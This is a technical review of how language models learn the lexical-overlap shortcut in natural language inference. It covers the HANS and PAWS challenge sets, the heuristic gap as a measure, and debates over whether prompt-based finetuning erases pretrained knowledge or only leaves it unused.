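# Shortcut heuristics in language models and their dependence on prompt format

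## What shortcut heuristics are and how a prompt turns a language model into a classifier

A shortcut heuristic is a decision rule based on a surface cue. The cue usually predicts the right answer, so the rule does well on ordinary examples, but it fails when the cue doesn't match the meaning. Many kinds of neural networks acquire such rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that seems to recognize cows but misses a cow on a beach because it has learned to detect grass. Language models learn to predict words from large bodies of text, and their best-studied shortcut is the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that follows it judges that one sentence entails another, or means the same, because the two share their words. For example, it will accept that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid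 the actor."

Shortcuts are easy to miss because the usual test doesn't detect them. Developers normally split a dataset at random, train a network on one part and test it on the other. This exposes a network that has only memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, since the cue is as useful in the test part as in the training part. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like, so it did well on new images with the same layout but performed no better than chance once position no longer indicated the answer.

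### Why models learn the overlap heuristic

Most research on the overlap heuristic uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The training pairs in the experiments below come from two English datasets: SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and MNLI, which covers several genres and has 392,702 training pairs. In both, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote hypotheses for it.

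That procedure probably explains much of the trouble. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they had to write an entailed sentence. They had much less reason to do this for a non-entailed one. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The overlap heuristic gives the right label for 2,158 of them (89%) and the wrong one for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" / "I care"), and a model can handle these with a second crude rule about negation. Only the other 128 pairs, in a dataset of nearly 400,000, are clear evidence against the shortcut.

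The pattern is less clear in SNLI. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) ranked SNLI's sentence pairs by the share of words the sentences have in common. Of the 1,000 pairs with the highest overlap, 50.8% are entailments, 40.7% are neutral and only 8.5% are contradictions, although contradictions make up a third of the dataset. High overlap in SNLI is therefore better evidence against contradiction than for entailment.

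Skewed counts show only that a shortcut is available. To test whether the training data had led InferSent to use one, Dasgupta and colleagues retrained the network, which encodes each sentence as a list of numbers, on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs in which word order often decides the label. Its accuracy rose from 45% to over 99% on comparisons and stayed at 85% on SNLI. So the network could use word order, but training on SNLI alone had not required it to.

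Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested more directly whether a classifier depends on the cue. Their software, *UNMASK*, prompts a language model to propose surface patterns, keeps those that correlate with a label, and then edits each pattern out of real examples while preserving the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern. They applied the method to BERT, an early pretrained language model, after training it on MNLI. Nine of ten candidate patterns passed, and the method found the overlap bias again, although nobody had specified it in advance.

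### The HANS challenge set

A challenge set is a test set with many examples on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built one for NLI, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), that targets three related heuristics. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic labels a hypothesis as entailed if it is made from the premise's words, in whatever order. With the subsequence heuristic, the hypothesis must be an unbroken stretch of the premise, and with the constituent heuristic, it must be a complete phrase or clause in the premise's grammatical structure. Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence is also a case of lexical overlap, so McCoy and colleagues made sure that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is a subsequence of its premise and none in the subsequence group is a constituent.

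For each heuristic, the table shows one pair on which it succeeds and one on which it fails, along with the accuracy of BERT after training on MNLI.

| Heuristic | Entailment (heuristic is right) | Non-entailment (heuristic is wrong) | BERT on entailments | BERT on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. / The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
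| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. / Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. / The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

A program generated the pairs from sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs. Each heuristic has five patterns that yield entailments and five that yield non-entailments, and each pattern yields 1,000 pairs, for a total of thirty subcases and 30,000 pairs. Every noun in the vocabulary is a plausible subject for every verb. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" because books do not read. HANS uses only the labels "entailment" and "non-entailment" because the line between "contradiction" and "neutral" was often unclear for these sentences. When a model trained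 on three labels answers "contradiction" or "neutral," the answer counts as "non-entailment."

McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models, one of which had no access to word order. All four were trained on MNLI and scored between 67% and 84% on its test set, with BERT highest. On HANS, all four were nearly perfect on the entailments. On the non-entailments, where chance is 50%, the older models never scored above 11% for any heuristic. BERT correctly classified 39% of the non-entailments with a misleading conjunction ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor") but none of those that swap subject and object.

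HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers scored 76% on it, and three annotators trained in linguistics scored 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels, 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, so the overlap heuristic does not explain their errors.

The zero on swapped subjects and objects is odd, because other tests had indicated that BERT can tell a subject from an object. Min, McCoy and colleagues considered whether BERT lacks the grammatical knowledge or has it but fails to apply it to inference, because MNLI contains so few examples that require it. They added about 400 pairs with swapped subjects and objects to MNLI. Accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs with relative clauses, a different construction, rose from 33% to 83%, which is hard to explain unless BERT already had some of the relevant grammar. Accuracy on passive sentences reached only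 13% even with 1,215 added pairs, so BERT may have lacked the knowledge needed for those. If a model has knowledge that its training as a classifier leaves unused, posing the task differently through a prompt might get the model to use it.

### PAWS and the Scramble Test

Two other challenge sets recur in this literature. The first, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), tests paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He made 108,463 pairs by swapping words within real sentences and by translating sentences into German and back, and people labeled them. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" have the same words but different meanings. BERT trained on Quora Question Pairs, a collection of questions from the website Quora, scored over 90% on that dataset but 33% on PAWS pairs made from it. Since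 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score 31%. The second set is the comparison sentences of Dasgupta and colleagues, which *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) calls the Scramble Test. In one pair, the premise is "The woman is more cheerful than the man," the hypothesis swaps the two people, and the correct label is contradiction.

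### The heuristic gap

An example is heuristic-consistent if the shortcut gives the right answer and heuristic-inconsistent if it gives the wrong one. The heuristic gap is a model's accuracy on the consistent examples minus its accuracy on the inconsistent ones. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) uses this gap to measure reliance on overlap.

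A model that answers "entailment" to every HANS example gets all 15,000 entailments right and all 15,000 non-entailments wrong. Its accuracy is 100% on entailments and 0% on non-entailments, which gives an overall accuracy of 50% and a heuristic gap of 100 points. A model that guesses at random also scores 50% overall, but its gap is zero. An overall HANS score near 50% therefore does not show whether a model follows the shortcut or guesses.

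Min, Yang and Wein (2025) reproduced the 2019 result in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*. Averaged over ten training runs on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and it answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS pairs. Because the consistent and inconsistent halves of HANS are equal in size, the accuracy gap between them is twice the percentage of "entailment" answers minus 100, or 89.4 points (2 × 94.7 − 100). Together with the overall score, this implies about 97% accuracy on the consistent half and 7% on the inconsistent half.

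The gap has two weaknesses as a measure. Every HANS pair has high overlap, so the gap cannot separate reliance on overlap from label bias, a tendency to give one answer more often than another whatever the input. The gap can also shrink without the model getting any better at the task. Bandel and colleagues finetuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI and tested it on the lexical overlap part of HANS. After one pass through the training data, accuracy was 97.3% on the entailment pairs and 3.6% on the non-entailment pairs, a gap of 93.7 points. After six passes, the accuracies were 62.0% and 43.5%, a gap of 18.5 points. The average of the two accuracies rose only from about 50% to about 53%, so the gap shrank mostly because the model answered "entailment" less often.

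The large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, improved on HANS, scoring 99.8% on entailments and 81.4% on non-entailments after a single pass. On PAWS the same model still had a gap of 70.9 points after six passes, so its success on HANS did not carry over to paraphrases. The gap should be read alongside the two accuracies, and many authors report the halves of HANS separately. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) still does so and uses accuracy on the non-entailments as its key measure of robustness.

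### From a sentence pair to an answer

A language model predicts words, so using it as a classifier requires a way to get labels from it. In one pair from HANS, which Utama and colleagues also use as an illustration, the premise is "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis is "The scientist resigned." The correct label is non-entailment, because the managers are the ones who resigned. The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, so the subsequence heuristic wrongly gives the label entailment. The BERT model of McCoy and colleagues was right on only 6% of pairs with this structure.

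In classifier-head finetuning, the model's input is the two sentences, one after the other, with a special marker in front. The model computes a vector **h**, a list of numbers, at the marker's position. A new output layer **W** turns that vector into one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training on labeled examples adjusts both the new layer and the model's existing weights. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, note that a task with two labels needs 2,048 new parameters for the large RoBERTa model. Three NLI labels need 3,072. Because the output layer starts with random values, it has no initial connection to the meaning of "entailment" or any other word, and everything it encodes comes from the labeled examples.

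A cloze prompt poses the task as a gap to fill. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, give the example "Mia likes pie? ____, Mia hates pie." The scientist pair becomes:

> The managers near the scientist resigned? ____, the scientist resigned.

The fixed text around the two sentences, here a question mark, a blank and a comma, is the template. The label words are the words whose probabilities count as the model's answer: "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the probability of label *y* for input *x* is

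$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_{M(y)} \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(\mathbf{w}_{v} \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

where **h** is the model's vector at the blank, *M(y)* is the label word for *y*, *V* is the vocabulary, and **w**<sub>v</sub> is the output vector that the model learned for word *v* in pretraining. Nothing in the formula is new to the model, so it yields an answer before any training on the task.

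The choice of label words matters because the words keep their ordinary meanings. Gao and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa on 16 SNLI examples per label and reached 77.2% accuracy with "Yes," "Maybe" and "No" in their natural roles. When they assigned the same words to the wrong labels, accuracy fell to 60.6%. Finetuning with a classifier head on the same amount of data reached 48.4%. People wrote the early templates by hand. A searched template comes from an algorithm that scores candidates on labeled examples, and it can look strange. One that Utama and colleagues took from Gao and colleagues puts "you are right" after the blank and uses "Fine," "Plus" and "Otherwise" as label words.

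HANS has two labels but the template has three label words, so the model's three probabilities must be converted into a two-way answer. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.40, "Maybe" 0.35 and "No" 0.25 on the scientist pair. Choosing the most likely word gives entailment, which is wrong. Adding the probabilities of "Maybe" and "No" gives non-entailment, by 0.60 to 0.40. McCoy and colleagues used the most likely label and found that adding made little difference, because their trained models nearly always put more than half the probability on one label. Utama and colleagues added the probabilities. The choice could change the score for a model with no training on the task, because its probabilities may be closer together.

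With a chat model, the user can ask, "If the managers near the scientist resigned, does it follow that the scientist resigned? Answer yes or no." The evaluator then converts the model's reply into a label. Min, Yang and Wein prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, without worked examples. It scored 82% on HANS, compared with 52% for their finetuned BERT. This doesn't show that prompting caused the difference, because GPT-4o is also far larger and had far more training.

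### What changes in each method

"Prompting" can refer to quite different procedures. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, distinguishes them by how much task-specific data they use and whether they update the model's weights. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only an instruction or template and the input. Prompting with in-context examples adds worked examples to the prompt, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, without changing the weights. Prompt-based finetuning keeps the template and label words but updates the weights by training the model to give the correct label word a higher probability.

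| Method | What the model reads | Existing weights | New parameters | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Template or question, with the input | Unchanged | None | Label words or written reply |
| In-context examples | The same, preceded by worked examples | Unchanged | None | Label words or written reply |
| Prompt-based finetuning | Template with the input | Updated | None | Label words |
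| Classifier-head finetuning | The two sentences | Updated | Output layer | Output layer |

A "prompted" model may thus have never trained on MNLI or have trained on thousands of its pairs, and that difference may be decisive for the overlap heuristic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* says that finetuning risks exploiting spurious features in the training data, and that zero-shot prompting may avoid spurious correlations unless they occur very broadly in the pretraining text.

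Researchers disagree about how much that exception covers. If the shortcut comes from datasets like MNLI, a model that is prompted without finetuning should not have it, and Utama and colleagues did find less of the heuristic in zero-shot models than in finetuned ones. But sentences that share most of their words may usually agree in ordinary text too, in which case a model could learn the shortcut in pretraining and still use it when prompted. Prompting may also change how the shortcut shows up, because the template, label words and scoring rule all affect the model's answers. The same model can therefore seem to rely on word overlap under one prompt but not another.

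## The view that prompting keeps pretrained knowledge and finetuning erases it

One explanation of the overlap heuristic is that finetuning causes it. On this view, pretraining teaches a language model a good deal about word order and grammar, and a zero-shot prompt lets the model use that knowledge by presenting the task as word prediction. Finetuning damages that knowledge by fitting the weights to a dataset in which sentences that share their words nearly always agree. Utama and colleagues argued for this view in 2021, reporting that their model got better at the standard test and worse at the challenge set as it saw more labeled examples.

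### Accuracy as the training set grows

Utama and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa-large with a handwritten template, separately on MNLI, SNLI and Quora Question Pairs (QQP), using 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per label. Small samples give unstable results, so they drew five random samples at each size and reported the median. They tested the MNLI models on HANS, the QQP models on PAWS and the SNLI models on the Scramble Test.

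Finetuning on 512 examples per label raised the model's accuracy on MNLI from 51.1% to 84.3% but lowered it on HANS from 62.6% to 54.8%. Scores also fell on PAWS and the Scramble Test, and three smaller models showed the same decline. Each cell below gives the zero-shot score followed by the score after this finetuning. PAWS scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the rest are accuracies.

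| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 51.1 → 84.3 | 62.6 → 54.8 | 51.8 → 29.6 | 64.7 → 50.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 → 74.4 | 58.1 → 49.9 | 41.5 → 26.9 | 56.4 → 48.5 |
| BERT-large | 45.3 → 70.9 | 55.4 → 50.0 | 33.4 → 26.3 | 54.8 → 49.5 |
| BERT-base | 43.5 → 63.2 | 55.9 → 50.1 | 50.8 → 29.1 | 49.9 → 42.6 |

The change was clearest on the lexical overlap part of HANS, where the zero-shot model had done best. With 512 examples per label, RoBERTa-large reached 100% accuracy on the entailments but fell below 10% on the non-entailments. Three templates found by search gave similar overall results. Ordinary finetuning still leads to the same failure on non-entailments. The BERT models that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on MNLI in 2026 averaged 9.5% on the lexical overlap ones and 1.4% on the subsequence ones.

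Utama and colleagues attribute the decline to the shortage of counterexamples in the training data. With 512 examples for each of three labels, the training set has 1,536 pairs. Based on McCoy and colleagues' counts for MNLI, a random sample of that size would contain about eight pairs that have complete overlap and fit the heuristic, and about one that contradicts it.

A larger training set also means more weight updates if the number of epochs (passes through the data) stays the same, so the decline could come from the extra data or the extra updates. To separate them, Utama and colleagues trained on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 epochs and on 512 examples per label for 1 to 9 epochs. In both cases, accuracy on the HANS non-entailments dropped in the early epochs and then stayed roughly level. With eight examples per update, one epoch on the larger set takes 192 updates, which the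 smaller set reaches after 16 epochs. After the same number of updates, the model trained on less data still scored higher on HANS, so the amount of data seems to matter more than the number of updates.

The template itself gave only slight protection. Classifier-head finetuning on 512 examples per label reached 81.4% on MNLI. Its score on HANS was 52.6%, 2.2 points below prompt-based finetuning. The difference was 2.8 points on PAWS and 0.3 on the Scramble Test. These differences are small compared with the 8 to 22 points that RoBERTa-large lost on the same tests through prompt-based finetuning.

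### The penalty on changes to the weights

This kind of loss is known as *catastrophic forgetting*. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that a network that learns task A and then task B can abruptly lose A, because training on B changes weights that A depended on. The paper's remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for A. Utama and colleagues treat the overlap heuristic as a case of catastrophic forgetting, with pretraining as task A and the sentence-pair task as B.

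Elastic weight consolidation needs data from task A to work out which weights matter, and people who finetune a language model rarely have its pretraining data. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, derived a version that does without it. They start from the loss on the pretraining data, −log *p*(θ | *D*), where θ stands for the model's weights and *D* for the data. Pretraining should have ended near a minimum of this loss, at weights θ\*. Close to a minimum, a smooth function is shaped like a bowl, so apart from a constant

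$$-\log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The matrix *H* describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. It has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to compute. Elastic weight consolidation therefore keeps one number per weight, the Fisher information *F*<sub>i</sub>, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to weight *i*:

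$$-\log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \tfrac{N}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of pretraining examples. Computing *F*<sub>i</sub> still requires pretraining data. Chen and colleagues remove this requirement by assuming that the Fisher information of a weight is independent of the weight itself, which lets them replace the separate values with one constant. This leaves the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights, multiplied by a single coefficient.

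The drawback of this assumption is that the penalty pulls every weight back equally hard, whether or not the weight has anything to do with grammar. An earlier paper on image networks, *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018), recommended the same simple penalty and reported that adding Fisher information did not improve accuracy on the new task. But that comparison concerns how well a network learns the new task, while this section is about what it retains from pretraining.

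Utama and colleagues add the penalty to the ordinary finetuning loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{FT} + (1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

*L*<sub>FT</sub> is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label word a high probability. They set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 5,000. The mixing weight α rises during training along an S-shaped curve,

$$\alpha(t)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k\,(t-t_0))}$$

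where *t* counts updates, *k* is 0.01 and *t*<sub>0</sub> lies 60% of the way through training. In a run of 1,000 updates, α starts at about 0.002, reaches 0.5 at update 600 and ends at 0.98. The weights hardly move at first, and by the end the model is training almost entirely on the new task.

Besides protecting the old weights, this schedule reduces the amount of finetuning. RecAdam, the optimizer Chen and colleagues built for the method, multiplies each task update by α after the usual calculation of its size. Over the 1,000 updates, α sums to about 400, so a run with the penalty gets roughly as much task training as 400 full updates would give. The reduced finetuning probably explains only part of the method's effect, since the number of updates mattered little in the tests by Utama and colleagues.

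### How much the penalty recovers

Utama and colleagues compared the penalty with a simpler way of preserving pretrained weights. They froze the bottom 6, 12 or 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers and finetuned the rest. The table gives median scores with 512 examples per label. Scores are F1 for QQP and PAWS and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
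|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt-based finetuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| With the weight penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Bottom 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| Bottom 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| Bottom 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

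The penalty raised all three challenge scores by between 5 and 8 points and lowered the standard scores by less than 2. On HANS, the benefit was largest for lexical overlap. On all three datasets, it was largest with moderate amounts of data, around 32 examples per label. But the penalized model stayed below the zero-shot score on every challenge set. It recovered about two thirds of the drop that finetuning had caused on HANS and only about a third on PAWS and the Scramble Test.

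Freezing the bottom 18 layers gave the best HANS score of any finetuned model, 61.6%, but lowered the MNLI score by almost 8 points. It also gave a worse Scramble Test result than ordinary finetuning did. Accuracy on this test of word order fell from 64.7% to 45.3%, even though the frozen layers still held whatever they had encoded about word order. The top six layers must have stopped using that information well, which is a problem for the idea that finetuning erases knowledge.

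More recent research also casts doubt on limiting the distance between weights as a way to control forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and finetuned models' outputs on the new task predicted forgetting better than the size of the weight changes, which did not predict it consistently. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks.

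In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) penalize changes in the model's outputs directly. Because the pretraining data is missing, they have the original model generate text, then use a penalty during finetuning to keep the model's predictions on that text close to the original ones. When they trained a small Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for designing hardware, the penalty almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of general and scientific knowledge. The method might also protect a model's handling of word order, but they did not test it on a set like HANS.

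### Whether finetuning erases the knowledge or leaves it unused

A model that stops using a piece of knowledge gives the same wrong answers as a model that has lost it. Min, McCoy and colleagues added swapped pairs to MNLI, and the resulting gain suggested that BERT knows some grammar that it does not apply to inference, which they call a "missed connection." Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words did not help, so the gain did not come from BERT learning that word overlap is generally unreliable. But the swapped pairs were in the training data from the start, so the experiment cannot show whether this knowledge survives finetuning on MNLI alone.

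Training runs by Bandel and colleagues give more direct evidence on this. After one epoch on the full MNLI training set, RoBERTa-base was right on 9.7% of HANS lexical overlap non-entailments. After six epochs on the same data, it was right on 76.8%, and its accuracy on the entailments had hardly changed, at 98.0%. RoBERTa-large reached 92.4%. Min, Yang and Wein likewise note that finetuning BERT for more than 10 epochs significantly improves its HANS results. If the first epoch had erased RoBERTa-base's knowledge of word order, five more epochs on a dataset with so few counterexamples would hardly have been enough to rebuild it. More likely, the knowledge was still there and the model learned to use it.

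This seems to conflict with Utama and colleagues' finding that extra epochs did not help, but the difference in data may explain it. The full MNLI training set has a few hundred counterexamples, while each of the samples they used had about one. Extra epochs give a model more chances to learn from rare examples only if the dataset contains some.

Experiments on forgetting in general also suggest that models can retain knowledge they don't use. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that many performance drops reflect a loss of "task alignment" and that the underlying knowledge remains. They found that freezing the bottom layers helped in four settings where a model learns tasks in sequence.

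Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how finetuning affects a model's ability to produce pretrained patterns and, separately, its ability to interpret them. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then finetuned them on sequences that used only some of these expansions. The models quickly stopped producing the missing expansions but could still interpret them. When a missing expansion appeared earlier in a sequence, the model represented it almost exactly like an equivalent one still in use, and predicted the next symbol just as well. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more finetuning.

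The same happened with ordinary language when a model pretrained on English and French was finetuned only on English. It stopped writing French within 100 updates, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. If French returned to the training data before they began to deteriorate, the model could immediately write it again.

Luo and colleagues also tried a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, similar to the one Utama and colleagues used. It protected the representations over long training but did not change the early drop in output. In the experiments on HANS, the drop came in the first epochs, so it looks more like the fast change in behavior than the slow loss of knowledge. If so, a weight penalty is poorly suited to the problem, which may be why it recovered so little on PAWS and the Scramble Test.

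In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a way finetuning can hide knowledge. They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of fictional people, then finetuned it on new people whose facts overlapped only with those of the second group. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered although those people never appeared again, and then slowly declined. They argue that the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, so early training shifts the representation of every fact, old and new, in the same direction. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model's output now favors the new answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift becomes a hindrance and training reverses it. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall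 of old facts.

Finetuning on MNLI could do something similar by shifting all overlapping pairs toward "Yes." That would fit RoBERTa-base's recovery between the first and sixth epochs, but it is a conjecture, since Palit and colleagues studied factual recall, not inference.

### How much the zero-shot model could do

The argument also assumes that the zero-shot model had a real ability that finetuning could damage, but the model was about equally weak on HANS and MNLI once guessing is taken into account. Utama and colleagues point out that it scored higher on HANS (62.6%) than on MNLI (51.1%). However, HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, so guessing gives 50% on HANS and 33% on MNLI. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the model achieved 25% on HANS and 27% on MNLI.

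A weak model can avoid a shortcut because it has not learned the task well enough to have a consistent rule. With very little training data, the classifier-head models answered HANS more or less at random, and so showed no sign of the heuristic. As soon as they learned something about NLI, they labeled nearly every overlapping pair an entailment. The early models' random answers are not evidence that they had a knowledge of grammar that the later ones lost.

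The zero-shot model still scored 12.6 points above chance on HANS, so it could tell some entailments from non-entailments, and finetuning removed more than half of that margin. Label bias, here a general reluctance to answer "Yes", may explain some of its success on the non-entailments, but that is a separate question. The smaller models' PAWS scores are another reason for caution. Zero-shot BERT-base scored 50.8, almost as much as RoBERTa-large, while BERT-large scored only 33.4. If these scores measured what the models had learned about word order in pretraining, BERT-large should not be so far behind BERT-base.

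Researchers who study image classifiers account for overall ability by measuring *effective robustness*. Across many models, accuracy on a standard test predicts accuracy on a harder or unusual one. Effective robustness is a model's actual accuracy on the second test minus its predicted accuracy. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that pretrained image models have high effective robustness partway through finetuning and usually lose it by the end, even though accuracy on both tests keeps rising. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes a similar loss in CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify images zero-shot.

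In question answering, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) found that zero-shot prompting and in-context examples gave higher effective robustness than methods that update the weights. For GPT models finetuned on a few examples, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024. These results support the claim that finetuning reduces robustness relative to what a model's standard score would predict. They do not show that the zero-shot model is the better choice, because a model can have high effective robustness and low accuracy. The HANS result is more serious than the image results in one respect, because accuracy on the challenge set itself fell.

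Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) challenge Utama and colleagues most directly, in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They argue that earlier work unfairly compared large prompted models with small finetuned ones. They used the same models for both methods, seven sizes of the OPT language model with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model got 16 examples, either in the prompt or as training data for prompt-based finetuning, and was then tested on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

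In the smallest models, as in those of Utama and colleagues, more training data improved standard scores while HANS scores stayed low. In the larger models, more data improved both. Mosbach and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier result to the size of RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters. Finetuning results did depend on when training stopped. When the researchers chose the stopping point by accuracy on the standard test, only the largest models did well on HANS. Some smaller models also did well when the researchers chose it by accuracy on HANS itself. But larger models benefited from more data with either method.

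Their results with in-context examples, which leave the weights unchanged, also suggest that keeping the pretrained weights is not enough to do well on HANS. When given examples from MNLI, most of the OPT models scored about the same on HANS as a constant answer would, and even the 30-billion-parameter model did well in only 4 of 10 runs.

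## The view that prompted models rely on the same shortcuts as other classifiers

Prompting may offer no special protection against the overlap heuristic if keeping the pretrained weights does not reliably prevent it. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) argue for this view in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*. They also explain why one might expect prompting to help. A classifier with a new output layer needs many labeled examples, and a large training set gives it more chances to learn cues peculiar to the dataset. Prompt-based finetuning works with a few dozen examples, which might be too few to teach those cues.

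To test this, they finetuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per label, using the handwritten template with "Yes," "Maybe" and "No." They then compared its accuracy between examples where a cue helps and examples where it doesn't, averaging over three random seeds.

### Cues with and without context

Kavumba and colleagues divide cues by what a model must read to use them. A context cue, such as word overlap, involves both the premise and the hypothesis. A contextless cue is in the hypothesis alone or, in a multiple-choice task, in the answer choices alone.

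Contextless cues come from the way crowdworkers write. In a sample of 8,500 MNLI pairs, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, found that 407 of the 461 occurrences of "no" in hypotheses were in contradictions. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, report that workers often wrote entailed sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal") and neutral sentences by adding a purpose ("to catch a stick").

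Researchers usually look for contextless cues by training a classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. If it beats chance, the hypotheses must contain cues to some of the labels. This test misses context cues, which can involve as little as one word of the premise. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a BERT classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw a single premise word.

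### Results on HANS

For context cues, Kavumba and colleagues used HANS. The table shows accuracy after finetuning on 48 pairs from MNLI or SNLI.

| Heuristic | MNLI: entailments | MNLI: non-entailments | SNLI: entailments | SNLI: non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 99.0% | 9.3% | 87.8% | 57.0% |
| Subsequence | 99.6% | 3.9% | 90.9% | 20.6% |
| Constituent | 97.4% | 8.9% | 95.3% | 17.6% |
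| Average | 98.7% | 7.4% | 91.3% | 31.7% |

The MNLI model has a heuristic gap of 91.3 points, about as large as BERT's when trained on all of MNLI. The SNLI model has a smaller gap of 59.6 points, for reasons that are unclear. Overlap is a strong cue in SNLI too, at least when it is complete. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs and only 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of the pairs with complete overlap are entailments. The SNLI results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points on the lexical overlap non-entailments.

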